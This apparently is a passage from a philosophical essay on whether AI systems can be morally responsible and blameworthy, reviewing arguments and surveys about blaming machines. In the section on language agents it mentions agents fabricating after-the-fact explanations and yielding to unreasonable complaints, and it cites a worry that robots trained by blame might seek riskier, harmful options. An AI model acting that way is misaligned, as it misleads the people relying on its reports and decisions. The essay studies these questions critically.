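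Véliz also argues that nobody can reduce morality to rules. An engineer might program a robot not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate a child. The engineer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another case he hadn't thought of. Semler, replying to a similar argument by other philosophers, says the problem is how people program machines, not a lack of consciousness. She seems to be right. A tender-hearted three-year-old who knows what a needle feels like would also try to stop the vaccination, because he doesn't yet understand why the nurse should go ahead.

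### The psychopath

Psychopaths are a harder case for Véliz than the three-year-old, because they are adults and often intelligent. She raises the case herself to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. She says psychopaths can report what other people think is right and discuss moral arguments, but feel no remorse, shame or sympathy for their victims. She agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they aren't full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons.

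But psychopaths do feel pain. A psychopath who has broken his own arm knows what it is like, and may still break someone else's without a qualm. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She adds that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may also be necessary, and that only beings that can feel can have them. She also suggests that psychopaths may feel less than other people, citing evidence that those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

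The reply is consistent, but it weakens her explanation of why algorithms fail. She had said that we must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. The psychopath has felt pain, so he must lack something else, apparently concern for other people. Even if the evidence about tolerance is sound, it doesn't change this much, because people with a high tolerance for pain, such as boxers, have still felt it, and many of them are kind.

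If concern for others is what matters, the example of the psychopath doesn't show whether a machine could have it, only that a being can feel pain without caring about others. Véliz's argument requires that nothing can care about others without feeling. To test that, we would need a being that reliably acted for other people's sake but felt nothing. No one has ever met such a being, and we don't know whether engineers could build one.

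It is also unclear whether psychopaths are exempt from blame. Suppose a psychopath cheats a widow out of her savings. He knows she won't be able to heat her house, explains in court exactly why the law forbids what he did, and says he wanted the money. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but choose to ignore it or aren't moved by it. If they aren't moral agents, she adds, that may be because they govern their own conduct poorly, not because they lack sympathy.

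The swindler is a problem for Himma too. If censure makes sense only towards those who can feel shame, and the swindler can't, then it would be irrational for the widow to censure him. Himma could reply that the swindler may still feel pride, or that shame was only an example. But the widow would hardly think that the rationality of her anger depended on whether he could feel pride, since she is angry because he knew what he was doing to her and did it anyway.

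One compromise is that the swindler did wrong but isn't responsible. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, allows for such cases by distinguishing deontic moral agents, whose acts can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, whom others can also properly hold responsible. If some agents are only of the first kind, the objection's original first premise is false, because something could do wrong without being open to blame. The weaker version, that only something that can answer for its conduct can do wrong, may survive. The swindler gave the court his reasons, but it is doubtful that he would ever see that they were bad and change his conduct for that reason.

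### Resting the premise on consciousness

If the second premise depends on consciousness, an objector has to show that machines don't have it. Véliz acknowledges that she can't prove there is nothing it is like to be an algorithm. But she can't prove it of a rock either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that algorithms feel. She suspects that feeling may require a living body, with a heart that beats faster in excitement and skin that sweats in fear. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever suffer in the way that punishment requires, but he doesn't try to prove it.

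The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed Véliz's suspicion about bodies into a theory. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes his article as probably the most developed case for a biological view of consciousness, and as a challenge to the prospects for conscious AI. But Seth allows that a machine of a different type from today's might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive". An objector who says that no machine could ever be conscious is therefore taking a disputed position that goes further than Seth's.

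His objection also loses an advantage over the objection from intentions, because Floridi and Sanders can ask how he knows that W has no feelings, just as they could ask other critics how they knew that W had no intentions.

Being able to feel pain wouldn't be enough to make W open to blame. Newborns and dogs feel pain, but we don't consider them blameworthy. The same would apply to W if it could feel pain but couldn't recognize a patient's refusal as a reason. Conversely, if Semler is right, a machine that could recognize such reasons and answer for what it did might be open to blame without feeling anything. The objector would do better to rely on W's inability to respond to moral reasons, which he can defend without a theory of consciousness. Semler's thesis argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states, can't respond to moral reasons, and lack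 moral understanding. That argument doesn't require settling whether they are conscious, though it needs rechecking as the systems change.

If W could suffer, people ought to treat it very differently. Sparrow observes that if robot soldiers could suffer in the way punishment requires, an army should worry as much about losing them as about losing human soldiers, yet the reason for building them was to spare soldiers. A hospital that insisted on a machine that could suffer for its mistakes would face the same difficulty. It would have to look after the machine's welfare, and staff could wrong the machine by blaming it for something it hadn't done.

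## Second premise: can blaming an artificial agent do what blame is for?

Floridi concedes to his opponents that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be "ridiculous". He might mean that it would be pointless or that it would be misplaced. Misplaced blame can still serve a purpose. A shopkeeper who blames the wrong boy for a theft may still frighten the real thief and satisfy the customers. Whether blaming a machine is pointless depends on what people achieve by blaming one another.

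Suppose a nurse mocks a confused old man, and his daughter blames her for it. The daughter may have several purposes, and philosophers have built theories of blame around most of them. Gogoshin (2024) surveys these theories in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. One purpose is to change conduct. Daniel Dennett argues that holding people responsible makes them behave more responsibly, and Victoria McGeer adds that criticism makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. Another is to get an answer from the nurse. Miranda Fricker thinks blame aims at remorse, which would bring the nurse to see the mockery as the daughter sees it.

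The daughter may also be protesting. On Angela Smith's view, she challenges the implication that her father's feelings don't matter, and wants the nurse or other people to acknowledge that they do. If other families are listening, she upholds a norm by showing them that she objects. T. M. Scanlon describes blame as a change in a relationship, so she might blame the nurse just by ceasing to trust her. Or she may want the nurse to suffer for mocking him.

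The nurse can answer the complaint or feel remorse only if she understands it, but the protest can reach the other families even if she never hears it.

### A reason to blame machines

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have some reason to blame machines, including machines that can't understand what anyone says to them. They limit the claim to systems that represent how things are, have goals, and act on both, and they assume that many existing systems qualify. Their argument runs as follows:

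1. Blaming people has several valuable effects.
2. If blaming things of another kind would have enough of these effects for the practice still to have a point, we have a pro tanto reason to blame them.
3. Blaming AI systems would have enough of these effects.
4. Therefore we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems.

A pro tanto reason counts in favour of doing something, but other reasons may outweigh it. Altehenger and Menges don't include retribution among the effects they rely on. They doubt that the suffering of the guilty is good in itself, and they doubt that blame can harm present machines.

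Altehenger and Menges's main example is a self-driving car that prioritises getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. A pedestrian who blames the car makes clear that her safety matters. She may start a conversation about how cars ought to treat people on foot, and she shows other pedestrians that she is on their side. None of this requires the car to understand her. Altehenger and Menges point out that people still condemn American slaveholders, who are dead and can't explain themselves or apologise. They do it for their own benefit, to get clearer about what was wrong and to avoid doing anything similar.

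Altehenger and Menges also extend Scanlon's account. In their example, a household replaces its butler with a program and trains it to put the staff plan ahead of searching the internet for deals. After working well for a long time, the program reverses these priorities by itself, and its faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The household stops relying on it and orders another program to replace it, much as an employer might take the job away from a careless butler. They count both responses as blame.

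Changing a machine's conduct is harder, because someone or something has to act on the blame. A human supervisor could review complaints and alter the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges even see some advantages over people, since a machine that has learned to act better won't give in to temptation, and a well-programmed one won't respond by blaming somebody else.

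The slaveholders are a poor model for the car because they could once have answered for what they did. Someone who thinks the car was never open to blame will compare it to a flood. If a woman publicly denounced a flood, her neighbours would learn that she cared about the people who drowned, but she would do better to denounce the council that neglected the drains.

Protest raises a similar difficulty. If protesting means rejecting a claim implicit in what someone did, somebody has to have made the claim. The car's priorities imply that a few minutes of a passenger's time matter more than a pedestrian's safety, but the people most likely to have accepted this, or to have failed to check for it, work for the manufacturer. Altehenger and Menges could answer that a learning system may end up with priorities that nobody chose. The pedestrian could then correctly say that the priorities were unacceptable,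 but she could say the same about a badly placed crossing without blaming the crossing.

The butler example shows how little some kinds of blame require of their target. People also stop relying on a ladder with a loose rung. The program differs from the ladder in that it makes decisions and used to meet a standard. But if ceasing to rely on something that makes decisions is enough for blame, Floridi already recommends blaming machines, since he wants people to monitor, repair and delete bad ones. His concession would then be a mistake about the word "blame".

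### Useful blame and deserved blame

Blame can be useful without being deserved. Villagers who blame an old woman for a failed harvest may reaffirm their values and feel closer to one another, but they are still wrong about her. Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether it makes sense to blame machines from whether machines are blameworthy, and they don't try to settle the second question.

They add that one of the main objections to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is that it harms her unfairly, and that this objection doesn't apply to a machine if blame can't harm it. The villagers' case partly supports them, since the worst part of it is the harm to the old woman. But the villagers are also wrong about the cause, and while they focus on her, nobody looks for the blight.

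Altehenger and Menges acknowledge that blaming a machine might let its designer or manufacturer off too easily, and that this danger may outweigh the reason to blame the machine. But they add that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and sometimes a victim needs support at once when the real culprit is out of reach. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who scolds the robot shows the customers it has kept waiting that she is on their side, though she could also show this by calling the manager.

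This argument counts against the idea that blaming a machine must be pointless. It does not refute the second premise, which concerns whether praising or blaming a machine would ever be apt.

### Do our practices require more than good behaviour?

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, tries to show that some robots could be responsible. She starts from Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is a fitting target of our practices of holding one another responsible, and asks what those practices actually test. Her argument has four steps:

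1. An agent is morally responsible if it has the capacity that our practices of praise and blame track and cultivate.
2. These practices track and cultivate only the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms.
3. Some robots could have that capacity.
4. Therefore some robots could be morally responsible.

To support the second step, Gogoshin points out that people can't observe one another's reasons. They rarely ask why someone did the right thing, and the explanations they get from wrongdoers are often rationalisations. She also argues that blame works mainly by hurting. In her example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The resentment may get the man to keep his next promise, but he already had a reason to keep this one before his friend resented him. Blame gives him another reason,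 to avoid being resented. In this way, she writes, people are "programming one another".

Humans need to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to learn this way. Gogoshin doesn't require this sensitivity of robots, which engineers could design to be just as reliable. She leaves others to determine whether engineers can build a robot that follows moral norms.

The second step understates how much people's praise and blame depend on motives. A man who visits his rich aunt every Sunday gets credit for kindness until his sister finds a letter showing that he wants to be in the will. The family then thinks less of him, though he hasn't missed a visit. Gogoshin accepts that theories of praise and blame distinguish between motives, but she thinks our practices can't apply the distinction well enough. Our practices may apply it badly and still track motives, just as a medical test that misses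 many cases of a disease is still a test for that disease.

Her account also has a strange result for wrongdoers. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes an agent responsible, even though other people treat them as responsible. So a robot that never steals could be responsible while a lifelong burglar would not be, though most people would say the burglar is clearly open to blame.

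Gogoshin admits that people might see no purpose in blaming a robot even for a mass killing. It couldn't feel guilt or be forgiven, so blaming it would leave a "blame vacuum" that people might fill by finding a scapegoat. She replies that an agent can be responsible even if it is never appropriate to blame it actively. She adds that victims often can't get what they want from human wrongdoers either, such as those struggling with addiction. In both cases, she proposes that social institutions make amends on the wrongdoer's behalf. The proposal is humane, but her first reply helps the objector, whose question was whether anyone could ever properly blame the robot.

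*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) requires less of any one machine. In Gogoshin's summary, Tigard starts from Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility and suggests that a machine can be responsible in one of these ways if it has the feature relevant to that kind. For example, a machine with no regard for others might not be accountable, but it could be answerable if its conduct reflected its own judgements. This fits the weakened first premise, that only something that can answer for its conduct can do wrong. Tigard concedes that his ways of holding machines responsible differ from the robust responsibility people ascribe to one another. He also thinks sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

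### Blame and training

Many people will say that feedback that corrects a machine is training, whatever the person giving it feels. A junk mail filter changes in the same way whether the user marks an email calmly or angrily. Gogoshin would answer that blame trains people too. That is certainly true of small children, but she also says that we don't regard mature adults as fitting targets of behavioural management.

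One difference between blame and training is what happens when the critic is wrong. If a user marks an email from a hospital as junk by mistake, the spam filter can't object, and it learns to treat similar emails as junk. Blame is an accusation, and the person accused can contest it. If a supervisor blames a nurse for somebody else's error, the nurse can say so, and the supervisor ought to stop blaming her.

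Even with people, blame may be unnecessary if the only goal is better conduct. Gogoshin, who assumes in a 2024 paper that AI systems can't be responsible in the basic desert sense, cites Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. The company once punished and fired assembly workers for mistakes, so workers hid small problems until they became big. It later treated workers who reported problems as valuable contributors, looked for deeper causes, and earned a reputation for quality. If blame can be a poor way to improve how people work, wanting to improve a machine is a weak reason to blame it.

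Cogley describes a future military robot that would respond to criticism in a more sophisticated way than an email filter. It would have "machine guilt", an unfelt counterpart of human guilt. The robot would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would change how it evaluated possible actions. The practical reason for this design is that fixed rules can't cover everything people do and any robot will make mistakes, so one that works among people needs to understand their criticism and learn from it.

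Cogley infers that such a robot could deserve blame, because it could act wrongly and acknowledge this to its critics. Suppose it deliberately bombed soldiers who were surrendering. The army could disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation. Cogley thinks the army would have the same kinds of reason for this as for punishing a soldier, such as deterring others, restoring trust and teaching that such acts are wrong. Sparrow thinks that anything we punish must suffer, and the robot wouldn't, so Cogley doesn't insist on calling this punishment. But if punishment hurts human beings only because they can't improve without the pain, a robot's ability to improve painlessly is an advantage.

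Destroying the robot wouldn't teach it anything, though other robots might learn. Cogley also recognizes that engineers could design a robot to revise itself as soon as someone told it it had done wrong, which would make punishing it unnecessary. Whether to punish it would then depend on how committed people were to a practice that resembles human punishment. But a soldier who killed prisoners would still face a court even if he immediately and sincerely resolved never to do it again, so people want more from his punishment than correction. Cogley can reply that punishing the robot would show the enemy that their dead mattered. An army could also show this by compensating the families, or by trying the officers who sent the robot if any of them were at fault.

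The robot is supposed to respond to criticism from the relevant people, but they make mistakes. If it revised itself whenever its commander said it had done wrong, his criticism would work like a click on the junk button in an email program. To be a fit target for blame, the robot would have to be able to tell him when he was wrong.

### Agents that explain themselves

Language agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks, have made these questions more practical. In a note to their paper, accepted in April 2023, Altehenger and Menges doubted that programs such as ChatGPT could take part in moral conversations, because the programs couldn't explain how they had reached their decisions. They were also unsure whether such programs could ask for forgiveness. An agent in 2026 can write out its reasoning before it acts, explain itself when a user objects, and try something else.

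Suppose a language agent manages appointments for a clinic. It cancels an old man's appointment to fit in another patient, and his daughter complains. The agent says that it treated the appointment as free because he hadn't confirmed it. It admits that many old people don't read their messages, restores the appointment, and adds a note to its stored instructions to have someone phone patients in future. It would be odd to call the daughter's complaint ridiculous when she has protested, received an answer and changed what the agent will do.

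But the agent may have made up its explanation afterwards. People often do this too, but the agent's explanation is easier to check than a nurse's because the clinic can rerun the agent with one fact changed, which it can't do with a nurse. The clinic can keep the bookings the same but mark the old man's appointment as confirmed. If the agent still cancels it, the missing confirmation probably wasn't the reason.

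The agent may also have given way only because someone objected. Chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with users who challenge a correct answer. The clinic could test for this by having someone complain unreasonably that the agent wouldn't give him a cancer patient's appointment for his routine check-up. If the agent apologised and gave him the appointment, it would be responding to displeasure instead of reasons. Gogoshin thinks people learn moral norms because they are sensitive to disapproval, but that sensitivity would be a defect in this agent.

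The note in the agent's instructions may also not last as long as a nurse's resolution. Another copy of the same model at a different clinic wouldn't know about the complaint, and this copy would lose the lesson if someone deleted the note. More lasting changes usually come from the developers, as they did at OpenAI after the Medicare breach. The company would have had good reason to make those changes even if the agent had understood every criticism.

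A fluent apology doesn't show that an agent would pass the clinic's tests. But if an agent only has to be able to answer for some of its conduct to be open to blame, one that passed the tests in a wide range of cases would be a serious counterexample to the modest second premise, that no existing artificial agent is open to praise and blame.

### How people respond to machines that do harm

Floridi's remark that nobody scolds a phone app is partly a claim about how people behave. In an experiment that Cogley cites, participants had to find seven items in a short time while a robot called Robovie kept score. The experimenters made sure everyone found more than seven, but Robovie always insisted they had found only five. Many participants became visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree. None held a vending machine accountable, and most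 held a human fully accountable.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared how people judge a robot, a man and a company. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people suffered serious health effects, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much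 blame Jarvis deserved.

The kind of agent made almost no difference to how wrong participants thought the action was, but they blamed the robot somewhat less than the man in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more. For blame, the effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for the kind of agent. Participants also generally credited the robot with as much knowledge as the man or the company. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wording, such as "had information", participants didn't favour it for the robot.

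Stuart and Kneer were surprised to find that, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people were harmed than if the rain prevented the harm. They favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot learning from such blame might come to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people. This would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to train machines using people's blame. But the effect was only just statistically significant and came from a single story.

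Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, based their experiments on real defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. In the first study, which had 200 participants after attention checks, a judge followed bail advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the second, with 194, either the program or a judge made the decision. Each participant considered eight cases, four with a program in that role and four with a human. The cases varied in whether the defendant got bail and whether he later reoffended. Participants then rated statements expressing eight notions of responsibility, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

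Participants blamed humans and machines to a similar degree, and regarded them as similarly liable and causally responsible. They were more willing to say of humans than of machines that they had the task, the authority, the skills and the obligation to protect defendants' rights or prevent further crimes. For both humans and machines, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision.

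"Similar blame" here seems to mean similar reluctance to blame, because participants ascribed blame and liability least of all the notions, even to humans. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. More interestingly, participants gave the program less authority and less of an obligation but about as much blame. We usually blame a person less if she wasn't in charge and had less of a duty. Some participants may have used "blame" loosely, as travellers do when they blame fog for a delayed flight. This suggestion fits Lima and colleagues' finding that ratings of blame tended to go with ratings of causal responsibility. They explain the link differently, however, by a theory in which identifying a cause is the first step towards blaming someone.

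The fertiliser study suggests that people don't always use the word so loosely. People who blame fog don't suppose that it knows anything, but participants blamed the robot more when it knew about the pollution, just as they did the man. They seem to have applied something close to the ordinary concept of blame. But Stuart and Kneer had told them that the robot knew and could make its own decisions, and we can't assume either about a real machine.

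The questions were also only about Jarvis, so participants couldn't assign responsibility to whoever built or deployed the robot, as people did in the experiments pooled in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*. The loose use of "blame" matters for reviews such as Tok, Powell and Guellaï's. If some people who blame a machine mean only that it caused the harm, blame is a poor sign that people see the machine as a moral agent.

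Stuart and Kneer accept that such experiments show at most that people apply the concept of blame to machines, not that they apply it correctly. They add that if people widely blame machines, this will eventually matter morally and legally, even if they are wrong to do so. That is probably true, since a jury that blamed a robot might let its manufacturer escape a fair penalty. But this makes it more important to ask whether the jury was right to blame the robot.

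### Responsibility by appearance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks philosophers should stop asking what machines are like inside. He argues that we can't inspect other people's minds either, so we hold them responsible because of how they appear to us and what we experience when we deal with them. Even a court can judge only by outward performance. He proposes that we ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to machines in the same way, to the extent that they appear similar to us, and leave their real moral status open. Some ascriptions are still better than others, because some reconstructions of what happened are more adequate.

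Courts treat appearances as evidence of something else. If new medical records show that a driver had a stroke just before he hit a cyclist, the court won't uphold his conviction merely because he appeared to be in control. Appearances were also misleading in the Robovie experiment, where the experimenters controlled the robot from out of sight but 71 per cent of participants thought it was working entirely by itself. A participant who had been angry with the robot would probably turn her anger on the experimenters when she found out, even though this wouldn't change how the robot had looked during the game.

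Coeckelbergh also says that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and punishment. If virtual blame is like hissing the villain in a pantomime, an objector can accept it, because the audience doesn't think the actor has done anything wrong. But Coeckelbergh applies the same rule to humans when the responsibility we ascribe to them is virtual, and he thinks that in practice we can judge them only by appearances too. This seems to imply that nobody should really blame anyone. To avoid this, he would have to say that humans are responsible in some way that a convincing robot is not, as the second premise claims.
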